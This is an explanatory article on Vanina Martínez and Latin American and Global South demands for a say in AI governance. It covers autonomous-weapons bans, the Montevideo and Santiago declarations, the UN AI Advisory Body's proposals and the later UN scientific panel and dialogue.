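# Vanina Martínez on Latin America and the Global South in AI governance

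## Vanina Martínez's work and the Latin American debate up to October 2023

María Vanina Martínez is an Argentine computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Barcelona. In 2023 and 2024 she sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts. By the time she joined, researchers and governments in Latin America had begun to argue that their region should help write the rules for AI instead of receiving them from the countries that build the technology. Martínez has published little on that question herself, and colleagues, campaigners and ministers made most of the argument.

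AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. The Global South is a political term, with no fixed list of members, for the countries of Latin America, Africa and much of Asia that are poorer or have less say in world institutions. Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. Capacity building means giving a country the trained people, computing power, data and institutions it needs to build, judge and regulate AI. It is part of the debate about rules because a government without its own specialists largely has to trust what a foreign company tells it about a system.

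Martínez earned her doctorate at the University of Maryland and did postdoctoral work at Oxford, according to the Dutch think tank HCSS, before moving to IIIA-CSIC in 2023. Between Oxford and IIIA-CSIC, she was an associate professor of computer science at the University of Buenos Aires, according to her Inter-American Dialogue profile, and a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. In 2018 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* named her one of ten AI researchers to watch.

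Martínez works in knowledge representation and reasoning, which involves writing down facts and rules in a form from which a program can draw conclusions. She studies what to do when the facts conflict or are uncertain. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a hospital database that lists two blood types for one patient would justify any answer to any question. One common remedy is to accept only the answers that hold no matter which of the conflicting entries one removes. With knowledge-based systems like these, a person can trace a conclusion back to the facts and rules behind it. That usually isn't possible with systems that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, a problem Martínez took up in her first writing on policy.

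### Autonomous weapons

That writing is mainly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In *La I.A., la nueva carrera armamentista y el rol de los científicos*, Martínez and Ricardo Rodríguez, a logician in the same Buenos Aires department, argue for an international ban. The article has no date, but it discusses a 2018 protest by Google employees.

It opens with manipulation. The authors write that recommender systems and voter profiling already steer opinion, and their example is Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. They add that force remains an option when persuasion fails, and that the armed forces of developed countries have started a new arms race to keep their military power. They see autonomy as a property that engineers could add to any conventional weapon, and they ask the reader to imagine a driverless car loaded with explosives.

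Autonomy is hard to define precisely, and they argue that settling the definition before banning anything leads to diplomatic inaction. They therefore use a working definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can find, identify and attack targets without human intervention, and then turn to the question of timing.

Martínez and Rodríguez want states to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons before anyone can build them. They draw a comparison with nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept the right to nuclear arms because they had tested them before the treaty existed, and Martínez and Rodríguez want to prevent any country from claiming the same exemption for autonomous weapons. They thought at the time that the science needed to build these weapons was still decades away.

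The early ban is one of eight proposals. The most ambitious is a treaty of non-development, which would allow AI for peaceful purposes only, with an International Artificial Intelligence Agency inside the UN to enforce it. The rest are more modest and reach well beyond weapons:

- ethical codes for AI in any device
- criteria for binding and non-binding law
- a social-impact protocol for deciding whether a new product should go on the market
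- more interdisciplinary research
- forums where legislators and social scientists sit with computer scientists
- ethics teaching for future developers

In this scheme, scientists have to explain what the technology can do, so that politicians neither dismiss the danger nor treat it as inevitable, and work out how to build systems whose behaviour stays within an explicit moral code. The authors end with a problem that some of their colleagues considered more urgent than killer robots, the use of opaque and biased algorithms in civilian decisions such as parole. The authors think publishing the code or the training data would not help much, because the systems are too complex to inspect, and they point to research on systems that can justify their own decisions.

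Enforcement is the proposal's weak point. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium and reactors. Martínez and Rodríguez would have their agency police the treaty, but they do not explain how it would tell a forbidden targeting program from a civilian drone's software.

Martínez and her co-author mention inequality between countries only in the two places already noted, the arms race among developed countries' armed forces and the five nuclear states. In the second, they object to a rule that binds some states and exempts others, but they do not discuss who drafts the rule. They do not argue that Latin America or the Global South should have a larger part in the negotiations, or discuss compute or capacity building. Neither author concludes that an early ban would mostly protect countries with no weapons programme of their own, though one could reason that way.

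Martínez came closer to making a regional demand in February 2020, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, held its second global meeting in Buenos Aires. More than 80 campaigners from 35 countries attended. She was one of five women who spoke at the opening press conference, along with the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams. According to the campaign's *Global meeting in Buenos Aires* (2020), the speakers jointly appealed to Argentina's new government and other Latin American countries to help launch negotiations on a ban treaty. The account does not attribute parts of the appeal to individual speakers.

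Martínez spoke about the technology that week in an interview with the Argentine news agency Télam, which appears in Notife's *Buenos Aires* (2020). She said that machines would never become conscious and pursue their own aims, as they do in science fiction. She worried instead that the weapons would run on software that attackers can hack and programmers can get wrong. She also said that such weapons could already be built with existing tools, which is hard to reconcile with the decades she and Rodríguez had allowed; perhaps she had changed her mind, or was thinking of cruder weapons. Development needs no great investment, she said, because free code is available to anyone. If that is right, rich countries' armies are not the only danger, and the weapons would be even harder for an agency to find. In the same report, María Pía Devoto, the campaigner who hosted the meeting, called for "our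 countries" to lead the negotiations.

### The Belén Communiqué

Three years later, governments in the region did take such a lead. Costa Rica and a local organisation, FUNPADEM, held a conference on autonomous weapons on 23 and 24 February 2023, where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué. It commits them to work together for the urgent negotiation of a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. In Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch describe it as the first such text from a regional meeting on the subject. Both advocate for the treaty, and their organisation co-founded the campaign. There is no sign that Martínez contributed to the communiqué.

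It shows what a region can and cannot do by acting together. A week earlier, the United States had proposed a political declaration on military AI, and the Netherlands had issued a "call to action" that it said 57 countries endorsed. Neither was binding, and both accepted that states would go on developing these weapons within existing law. The Latin American and Caribbean states proposed a different kind of rule, but their numbers were not enough to get it adopted. The diplomatic talks took place under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so one country can block what all the others want. Russia had done so repeatedly since 2021, and Docherty and Wareham also name India and the United States among the states that resisted a treaty.

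Their answer is to use a different forum, such as the UN General Assembly, where states can decide by vote. The process that led to the treaty banning nuclear weapons began there. The communiqué leaves room for such a move by mentioning "other multilateral fora". The objection is that no nuclear-armed state joined that treaty, and thirty small and medium-sized countries that get a rule written by vote still cannot make the countries with the weapons sign it.

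### The Montevideo Declaration

Two weeks after the Costa Rican conference, the region's researchers made their own joint statement, the Montevideo Declaration, about AI in general. KHIPU, a Latin American meeting that trains students and researchers in machine learning, held its second edition in Montevideo from 6 to 10 March 2023. Beforehand, the organisers asked participants why the region's cultural diversity matters for AI. Most answers stressed that Latin Americans generate data for AI but have too small a part in developing it. According to KHIPU's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2023), the survey helped prompt the declaration, which over 200 people wrote and signed.

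Later texts picked up the demand that AI for the region be made for and with Latin Americans, as researchers and developers, and that they not serve merely as suppliers of raw data or low-value annotation (manually labelling images and text so that a model can learn from them). Luciana Benotti, a signatory and computational linguist at the National University of Córdoba, told the journalist Bruno Massare that the region hands over raw data and gets AI back, much as it exports grain and imports processed food. In *Automatización y dependencia*, Massare (2023) also quotes Fernando Schapachnik, another signatory and the director of Fundación Sadosky, a public-private body for computing policy in Argentina, as saying that the region did not want to be a mere consumer or a source of cheap labour.

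The signatories' second demand is sovereignty over strategic and regulatory questions. The only means they name is education, to produce "people at the highest level" with the habit of critical thinking, and they cite KHIPU as an example. The meeting cost about $267,000 in total and funded travel for 115 people from the region.

Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital-rights group, published the full text within days. It goes further on risk than its best-known lines suggest. The signatories want clear standards for classifying AI systems by risk, and instruments to prevent, detect and even suspend the use of systems with unacceptable risks. They also want productivity gains to bring better working conditions. However, they do not ask for seats in international bodies. By sovereignty they mean the power to decide at home, which a country could have even if others wrote the world's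 rules without it. Schapachnik went a little beyond the text, telling Massare that he would favour supranational regulation combined with a local agency.

Massare presents the declaration partly as a reply to the open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It could not have been a reply, because the letter came out later in March.

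It is unclear whether Martínez signed the declaration. Fundación Vía Libre names a dozen supporters, including Benotti and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, but not Martínez. The declaration has some 200 signatories, so she may still have signed it. Her colleagues made the remarks about grain and cheap labour, and neither those remarks nor the declaration can be treated as a statement of her views.

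Her link to a UNESCO study of the same year is firmer, though modest. In *Inteligencia Artificial centrada en los Pueblos Indígenas*, González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto (2023) credit "Vanina Martínez (CONICET)" as one of ten people who provided input and technical comments. They do not specify which parts she advised on, and they take responsibility for the opinions in the study. The co-author, Cristina Martínez Pinto, is a different person.

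The study applies the argument about data and labour within the region itself. Latin America and the Caribbean have more than 800 indigenous peoples, and close to 30% of their members live in extreme poverty. González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto describe a circle in which poorly executed policy leaves communities without an internet connection, so people do not acquire digital skills and have no part in making technology, which then ignores what they know. Digital skills are scarce across the region, where only 7% of people report ever having written a computer program. González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto ask that indigenous peoples control their own data and take part as creators of technology, not just as objects of study. This complicates the case for regional sovereignty, because a ministry in Lima or Mexico City may gain a say over AI without giving one to Quechua or Maya speakers.

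### The Santiago Declaration

Massare wrote in May 2023 that the Montevideo declaration had not yet drawn a political response. In September, the science committee of Argentina's lower house recommended a resolution welcoming it (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, *Orden del Día Nº 740*, 2023).

In *Desafíos e impactos de la inteligencia artificial*, Costa, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), a University of Buenos Aires team working for the government, gave a franker picture of Argentina's position late that year. They quote the Montevideo signatories on the first page of their introduction. They found that nine separate parts of the executive had AI initiatives, with no coordination among them. The national recommendations of June 2023 were voluntary and made no provision for monitoring or investigating accidents. The team also judged that what companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu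 develop is, in principle, beyond the reach of the Argentine state. This is perhaps the best practical reason for a country of Argentina's size to look for allies, though Costa and colleagues do not make that argument.

Governments took that step at a ministerial summit in Santiago de Chile on 23 and 24 October 2023, held with support from UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank. Twenty countries signed the outcome document, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023). At the summit, CAF said it wanted the region to set AI policy as a bloc.

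The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), from the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, credits the researchers' Montevideo Declaration in two footnotes. One is attached to the passage on making AI for and with the people of the region. The ministers copied this passage almost word for word, including its references to raw data and low-value annotation, but added a clause about national and regional priorities and capacities. The other footnote is attached to a line on respecting cultural and other differences and not deepening inequality.

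Elsewhere the ministers were more cautious than the researchers. Their text refers to autonomy and independence in decision-making but does not use the word "sovereignty". The researchers had proposed risk standards and the power to suspend dangerous systems, while the ministers agreed to begin analysing whether they need new legal frameworks. The researchers also wanted proactive measures against unemployment, whereas the ministers undertook to monitor the effects on jobs and consider protection where it proves justified.

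The ministers also warned that developing countries had been absent or poorly represented in the bodies that coordinate and govern technology worldwide. This is the representation gap, the absence of many countries from the forums where international AI rules are discussed. With this claim, which they took from the UN Secretary-General's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* and cited in a footnote, the ministers went beyond wanting control at home and demanded a part in writing the rules. They made two practical proposals, to coordinate positions on the future of AI in the region and the world, and to share infrastructure and compute. Chile's foreign minister, Alberto van Klaveren, said at the opening that such initiatives were key to raising the region's representation in global discussions of AI standards, as La Región Hoy reported.

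The governments agreed on a smaller step, a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean. They put Chile in charge of the group and asked for a first meeting in the first half of 2024. Each country promised to name a contact person. The declaration contains no budget and no date for the council. The ministers did continue to meet, holding their third meeting in Santo Domingo in June 2026, according to the *Declaración de Santiago* entry in the OECD's policy database.

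## The UN advisory body, October 2023 to September 2024

On 26 October 2023, two days after the ministers' summit in Santiago ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) for twelve months. He asked its members to analyse how the world governs AI and recommend improvements. At the launch, Guterres said their recommendations would feed into preparations for the Summit of the Future in September 2024, especially the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a planned agreement among states on digital technology.

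### How the UN chose the members

The UN held an open call in which the public could suggest names through a web page until 31 August, according to Monitoreamos' *La ONU pide candidatos para su grupo de expertos sobre inteligencia artificial*. It received more than 2,000 nominations and picked 39 people from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

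Three of the 39 members were Latin Americans. Besides Martínez, the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Estela Aranha, a lawyer who advised Brazil's justice minister, and Jimena Viveros, chief of staff to a judge of Mexico's Supreme Court. Craig Ramlal, an engineer at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad, was the only member from the Caribbean. These four held about 10% of the seats, while Latin America and the Caribbean has 17% of the UN's member states and about 8% of the world's people. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony also had one executive each on the body. Google's James Manyika was co-chair, alongside Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI.

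The members delivered an interim report in under two months, spent five months consulting more than 2,000 experts and other interested people, and wrote the final report in under three months. The interim report set out principles for any new institution, among them that AI governance should be inclusive and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law.

### Martínez's part

Martínez served on the body in a personal capacity, not as Argentina's representative. Guterres said at the launch that all the experts would serve on that basis. *Debates globales en Inteligencia Artificial y el rol de Argentina* (Porta, Scasserra and Sforzin, 2023) nevertheless includes an interview in which the economist Sofía Scasserra said that the UN had chosen Martínez among 34 experts (there were 39) "to represent Argentina". The confusion is understandable, because the UN's appointment list printed "Argentina"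 after Martínez's name, though she worked in Barcelona. It also printed "Zimbabwe" after the name of Manyika, who worked at Google.

The distinction mattered in practice because Argentina changed government on 10 December 2023, six weeks into the body's term. Scasserra did not know what would happen to the country's own AI offices, but Martínez's seat did not depend on either government. Scasserra also said that Argentina had put specialists forward for the body. That may well be true, but being nominated by a government does not make an expert its delegate.

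The case for giving Latin America and the Global South a say in writing AI rules rests on four claims: a few countries and companies will otherwise write them, compute and data are unequally shared, poorer countries need capacity building, and Latin American countries must cooperate. No public statement on any of these claims by Martínez as a member of the Advisory Body has been found.

Martínez's closest comments on this subject predate the advisory body and concern capacity. They appear in the 2022 book *Inteligencia artificial y política*, in a chapter based on interviews with her. She says that science and politics speak completely different languages, which causes trouble in every state and in organisations such as the UN and UNESCO. She thinks translators between the two would be more useful than training programmers in politics or politicians in AI. A translator, she says, needs a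 scientific education and work experience in the field they will help. Martínez doubts that one translator would be enough, because the gap is so wide that it takes a chain of them.

Her example is the UN's institute for disarmament research, where a team with mixed training explains political concerns to scientists and technical problems to politicians. She says some other countries may have begun to build similar structures. A government without such people will struggle to judge AI or negotiate about it, so the chapter supports the claim about capacity. But Martínez presents the difficulty as global, and reading the chapter as a demand on behalf of the South would overstate her point.

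### The argument of the final report

In September 2024 the members published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, with a Spanish edition, *Gobernanza de la IA en beneficio de la humanidad* (2024). They called it "a majority consensus" and stated that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The report is therefore evidence of what most of the 39 members accepted, but not of what Martínez thought of any particular sentence.

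The members observe that AI crosses borders at every stage. Its raw materials, from critical minerals to training data, come from all over the world, and companies deploy general-purpose systems far from where they built them. The resulting wealth and power are concentrated in a few places, but a bad decision may cause harm worldwide. The members add that nobody understands how these systems work well enough to control their output fully, and that those who decide to release them do not have to answer for it. They conclude that national governments and regional organisations are indispensable but cannot govern AI alone.

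They give two separate reasons for including more countries. One is fairness, since people should have a meaningful say in decisions about a technology that affects them. The other is effectiveness. If rules cover only some countries, developers can move to where safety standards are lowest, and an incident whose causes lie in several jurisdictions is hard to trace. A government that doesn't care about fairness could still accept the second reason. But that reason supports wide coverage more than shared authorship, because a rule drafted by seven countries and adopted by 193 would also prevent a race to the bottom. The case for shared authorship depends mostly on fairness, or on the further assumption that countries are more likely to keep rules they helped write.

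### The representation gap

To measure who was missing, the UN AI Advisory Body took seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and checked which states had endorsed them or taken part:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
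- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement, from the second (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. Another 118 countries took part in none. The UN has 193 members, so the second group makes up 61% of them. The absences are very unevenly spread:

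| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

This is partly a result of which initiatives the advisory body chose. Only G7 members could join the G7's statement, so no other country could have taken part in all seven initiatives. The body also left out regional agreements, such as the Santiago Declaration, and everything done at the UN, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. It did not count countries as taking part in an initiative if only the European Union or the African Union had joined on their behalf.

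The count also gives every state equal weight, regardless of population. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico belong to the G20 and have more than half of the region's people, so the 25 absent countries of Latin America and the Caribbean are mostly small. Worldwide, the share of people whose government was absent is also well below 61%, because China, India and Indonesia are in the G20. Artigas therefore overstated the problem when she said in UN News' *The UN’s role in setting international rules on AI* that all discussions so far had been confined to a few companies and governments of the Global North.

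In another respect the figure overstates countries' influence, because a country that signed a finished text counts the same as one that drafted it. Attendance can also grow without changing whose concerns come first. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) makes this complaint about the years that followed, arguing that the growing number of high-level events on AI had helped to produce a framework that marginalises many developing countries' priorities. The South Centre is an organisation of developing countries, so it has an interest in the matter, but its complaint is about influence, which the count does not measure.

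### Compute, data and the power to regulate

A country needs trained people, data and compute to check an AI system as well as to build one. A ministry might buy a foreign program that predicts which children are at risk of neglect. To find out whether it wrongly flags poor families, officials would need records of local cases with known outcomes, someone who can design the test, computers to run it, and a legal right to examine the program.

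Checking a program of this kind takes little compute, so the likely obstacles are a lack of specialists and access. Compute matters more for the largest general-purpose models, because thorough testing means running an expensive system many times. Also, only the developer knows what went into the training data. The Advisory Body describes an imbalance of information between companies with costly AI laboratories and the rest of the world.

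Galdon Clavell (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of working AI systems by outsiders across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years, while governments in those regions were running hundreds of documented algorithms. Galdon Clavell audits such systems for a living and stands to gain from more audits, but her own cases also show that lack of capacity is not the only problem, since audits can remain unpublished even when someone has the skill to do them. She completed one audit of a national system for predicting risks to children in Latin America and another of a national system that matches people with jobs, and neither audit has been released.

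The laws show a similar pattern. Governments in the Global South are adopting AI policies, but usually ones that companies do not have to obey. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a survey of national policies, 78% of the frameworks that cover a given policy area in the Global South are non-binding, against 42% in the Global North. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the survey recorded 76 cases in which rules became more enforceable, only nine of them in the South.

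Weak capacity probably explains part of this, but a government may also choose voluntary guidelines to avoid frightening off investors. Scasserra saw both causes in Argentina in 2023. In the interview that Porta and colleagues published, she said that regulators and policymakers lacked knowledge of the subject. She also described a problem that more compute would not solve: anyone who proposed to regulate AI looked like an enemy of technology.

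### The seven proposals

The members made seven recommendations. They compared the panel of scientists and the policy dialogue to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN climate conference, with one body to establish the facts and the other to discuss what to do about them.

The scientific panel was meant to close the information gap between AI companies and governments. Experts from several disciplines would serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. They would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, its risks and where scientists agree, along with quarterly digests on uses of AI for development and special reports when new dangers appeared. A ministry without AI specialists could then rely on an impartial source, which is close to the translation Martínez had asked for in 2022. Nobody has shown that the idea came from her, and the advisory body's members name the climate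 panel and the UN's committee on atomic radiation as their models.

The policy dialogue addressed the representation gap most directly, because every UN member state could attend. Governments would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings in New York and Geneva, to compare how they regulate AI and to discuss problems that cross borders. The advisory body's members hoped the dialogue would make national rules compatible and keep states from competing to have the weakest ones, but they did not propose that it govern all aspects of AI.

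An AI standards exchange would also address poor coordination at the technical level. Standards are the detailed specifications that engineers and inspectors use to decide whether a system is, for example, accurate or safe enough. If they differ between countries, a system that passes in one may fail in another.

Three more proposals concerned sharing the benefits of AI. A capacity development network would help countries train people and build institutions, a global fund for AI would help pay for what they could not afford, and a global data framework would cover the data AI depends on. The framework follows from one of the members' guiding principles, that countries should govern data and AI together and promote data sets open to common use. These three proposals are the most relevant to the power to build and check AI, and they would also cost the most.

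The seventh recommendation was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, close to the Secretary-General, to coordinate the other six. Many UN agencies already dealt with some part of AI, but none had a mandate to deal with all of it.

The members considered an international agency with enforcement powers among possible institutional models but did not include it in their seven recommendations. Artigas opposed the idea publicly, as Burleigh (2024) reported in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international agency*. In her article with Ricardo Rodríguez, Martínez had wanted such an agency to enforce a treaty against military AI. The recommendations needed only a majority consensus, so their content does not show whether she changed her mind, lost the argument, or considered the weapons treaty a separate matter.

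### Derechos Digitales' criticism

The proposals assume that governments in the Global South will use greater power over AI to benefit their citizens. Derechos Digitales, an organisation founded in 2005 that defends digital rights in Latin America, gave the Advisory Body reasons to doubt this in its submission. It wrote that Latin American governments were experimenting with AI in public services with deep disregard for human rights standards. It also asked the body to support bans on systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and a moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk ones. Its example was technology that recognises people at a distance in public spaces by their faces or other bodily features.

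None of the seven proposals is a ban or a moratorium. The members based their principles on human rights law but left it to states, the same ones Derechos Digitales was criticizing, to decide what to prohibit.

The organisation's third point also raises a problem for capacity building. Several of the Latin American deployments that worried it had come about through international cooperation, so foreign money and expertise had already helped governments acquire systems that put people's rights at risk. A global fund could do the same on a larger scale unless it paid for independent checks along with the technology and gave the people affected some say in what it bought.

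### Influence and speed

A seat at the UN may bring little influence while a few companies own the compute and decide what to build. The members partly concede this, writing that representation and coordination are not enough unless commitments lead to results. Their panel could publish information companies volunteered, but they gave it no power to compel disclosure.

Countries without compute may have other sources of bargaining power. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that India, Singapore and certain coalitions of Global South countries could have considerable influence in preventing an AI catastrophe. It bases this partly on how companies build and use advanced models, and partly on such countries' record of shaping multilateral rules. Most Latin American states have neither India's large market nor Singapore's wealth, so the point about coalitions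 is the relevant one for them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) adds that Latin American countries could pool resources and expertise and avoid duplicating work, which would help the smaller ones most. Sharing a team of inspectors seems more feasible than jointly building a data centre to rival the largest.

The reply is convincing for rules about how companies may use AI within a country's borders. A government can refuse to buy a system, or require tests before it is sold, without owning any advanced chips. But it can do very little about a model still being trained on another continent, and it can lose even its domestic powers by treaty. Scasserra warned in 2023 that while UNESCO and the UN discussed ethics, negotiators at the World Trade Organization and in free trade agreements were working on binding rules that would prevent audits of algorithms. She was wrong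 to call the World Trade Organization the only international body working on binding rules, since the Council of Europe was then drafting its convention. Her warning still matters to a government deciding where to send its few experts, because the forum with the most seats may not be the one that makes binding rules.

Forums with many countries are also slow, and AI changes quickly. In the talks on autonomous weapons, where decisions needed consensus, a single country could hold up all the others. The Advisory Body had members from 33 countries and finished its work in under a year, but that only partly answers the concern, because its members spoke for themselves and could settle for a majority view, while diplomats need instructions from their capitals. The policy dialogue would avoid deadlock mainly by not trying to produce binding rules, which makes it quicker but weaker. For urgent dangers,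 the members relied on the panel's special reports, which would not need a vote by governments.

Speed is a disadvantage for the countries that the members wanted to bring in. A large foreign ministry can put a team on a negotiation at a few weeks' notice, but a small one may have only one official for all of digital policy. Two meetings a year on known dates would at least give that official time to prepare.

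## What became of the demands for inclusion since September 2024

Martínez spoke most directly about the Global South in the month the Advisory Body published its final report. She was due on the opening panel of Foro DemocracIA, a one-day meeting about AI and democracy in Latin America, held in Buenos Aires on 24 September 2024, according to El Cronista's *Cumbre de inteligencia artificial en Argentina* (2024). ADEPA, the association of Argentine news publishers, reported that she warned there that the world risks putting the interests of the countries and actors with political and economic leadership in the technology "above humanity".

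Martínez's warning, made in her own name, is close to the first claim in the case for the South, that a few countries and companies will otherwise write the rules. The organisers had billed her as a member of the Advisory Body, so the warning is an exception to her public silence on the subject during her term. Just before it, ADEPA quotes a complaint that existing initiatives are valuable but leave out most of the world. ADEPA presents the complaint as the panel's view, but Martínez may have said it too, since her warning begins with "así" (thus).

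On 9 December 2024, Martínez was one of five speakers in an online discussion. The programme, Inter-American Dialogue's *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to the Rule of Law* (2024), asked what part the UN and other international bodies play in AI governance and how far voices from the Global South are heard. The organisers' questions don't show how she answered. No statement by Martínez from 2025 or 2026 on the Global South's part in AI governance has been found. Her publications from that period are about military AI.

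### Martínez and the commission on military AI

The Dutch foreign ministry initiated the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The South Korean diplomat Byung-se Yun chaired it, and Martínez was one of its 31 expert advisers. Jimena Viveros, her Mexican colleague from the Advisory Body, was one of its 17 commissioners and sat on its five-person drafting committee.

GC REAIM's commissioners published their conclusions in *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. They state that they and the chair are solely responsible for its views. They thank three advisers for sustained work on the text, and Martínez is not one of them.

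Martínez and Ricardo Rodríguez had wanted to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, while the commissioners mostly discuss how armed forces can adopt AI responsibly. This difference does not mean she had given up on a ban, since Stuart Russell, one of the commissioners, had called for one in *Nature* in 2023.

Her own contribution is a policy note with two colleagues, *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding* (Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez, 2025), which argues that rules for military AI need precise, shared definitions. If states prohibit AI systems that behave in a certain way, an inspector must first decide whether a given system is AI. A definition that requires the ability to learn from data leaves out expert systems, which follow rules that a human specialist wrote. If the prohibition covers only behaviour that programmers spelled out, it misses behaviour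 that emerges when many simple parts interact. The note's example is an ant colony, where each ant does something simple and together they build a nest. A swarm of surveillance drones would be just as hard to classify.

They also imagine two trading partners. Country A counts any program that turns an input into an output as AI, while country B counts only programs that mimic human intelligence. They expect A's exporters to have trouble in B's market. It seems more likely that B's exporters would have trouble, because A would regulate their ordinary software as AI, but the mismatch would be a nuisance either way.

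The remedy they propose is an ontology, a tool from Martínez's field. In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them, which a computer can process. One existing example is IEEE 7007, a 2021 standard for ethically driven robots from the engineers' association IEEE. In it, an agent applies a plan that must satisfy norms. A "social collection", such as a government, a community or a company, influences which norms apply. The standard defines a robot as a kind of agent, so its specifications for agents also apply to robots.

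Prestes and colleagues want standards like this one to be the main reference for debates on military AI, with new ones written to cover whatever is missing. In her article with Rodríguez, Martínez had warned against waiting for a definition before agreeing on a ban. The two positions are compatible if definitions are worked out during the negotiations, and the note does recommend developing technical standards in parallel with regulation. Still, a government that wanted to stall a weapons treaty could quote the note to justify a few more years of work on terminology.

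Although the note does not discuss the Global South, it mentions a Latin American government trying to shape the rules. In March 2024, Brazil proposed IEEE 7007 to the talks on autonomous weapons as a basis for confidence-building measures between states. This kind of influence requires expertise but very little compute. It is limited, however, because states could agree on the whole structure of agents, plans and norms and still disagree about whose norms go into it, which is what the argument over inclusion is about.

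The commission drew on part of the note in its conclusions. Prestes and colleagues ended the note by asking for a "centralized and trustful source of information". The commissioners cite them in recommending an international collection of AI concepts and definitions, and call a "centralized and trustful repository" an important step towards that collection.

### States with little military AI

The commissioners treat the divide between AI "haves" and "have-nots" as a danger to peace. They write that unequal access to data, resources and talent can entrench imbalances between states, whether through alliances, arms exports or informal connections, and warn of clientelism and even "digital neo-imperialism". States also depend on private firms, which increasingly control the large datasets, advanced models and cloud infrastructure. The commissioners think only a handful of states can afford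 to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work.

According to GC REAIM, states and armed groups already use AI and commercial manufacturing to produce cheap attack drones. Martínez made a similar point in 2020, when she told Télam that developing such weapons does not require a large investment. A poor country may therefore face or buy AI weapons long before it can test them.

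Testing is a large part of what the commissioners ask for. They want states to test systems throughout their working life and to keep records of the training data, the model's settings, software patches, outputs and the points at which humans intervened. A ministry that buys its system abroad will not have much of this information, because the supplier holds it. The commissioners also ask companies to adopt rules on disclosure to their clients, but a small buyer has little leverage if a company refuses.

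For states that lack expertise, the main proposal is a network of specialists from different regions, with a central hub. It would keep shared collections of testing standards, military AI policies and incident reports. The commissioners sketch a database listing each system's intended uses, its known risks and how its makers tested it. An official in a small defence ministry could look up a product there before signing a contract. States would also assess their own readiness and review one another's.

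Secrecy is an obvious difficulty. The commissioners observe that militaries classify many of their systems and procedures. The states with the most information to put into the database also have the most to hide, so they may share general standards but little about particular weapons. Another concern, which Derechos Digitales raised about civilian AI, is that efforts to build capacity can end up helping with acquisition instead. The network is meant to spread knowledge for "capability and capacity building", and a military could use that knowledge to adopt AI faster as well as to reject a bad system.

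Latin Americans took part in the commission mostly as individuals. Between July 2024 and the report's publication, GC REAIM held meetings in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe, but none in Latin America. In the report, it thanks ministries from Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom for comments during the drafting, but none from Latin America. Viveros could influence the text, and Martínez and her co-authors could submit a note, but none of them could make commitments on behalf of a government.

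### Seats at the UN

The demand for seats had more success at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 by consensus, creating two of the bodies that the Advisory Body had proposed, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations as co-facilitators, so a Latin American country helped settle how the new institutions would work.

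The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026. Their job is to assess the policy-relevant scientific evidence on AI's effects and present a report every year to the Global Dialogue, which is open to all member states and first met in July 2026. The Advisory Body had found that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. All of them can now attend at least one forum on the subject.

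The Advisory Body proposed that the forum meet twice a year, but states agreed to one annual meeting. The forum and the scientific panel also exclude military AI, the subject Martínez has worked on longest. The Advisory Body had written that the world needs clear red lines on military AI, including one against relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. GC REAIM would like a similar scientific panel for military AI.

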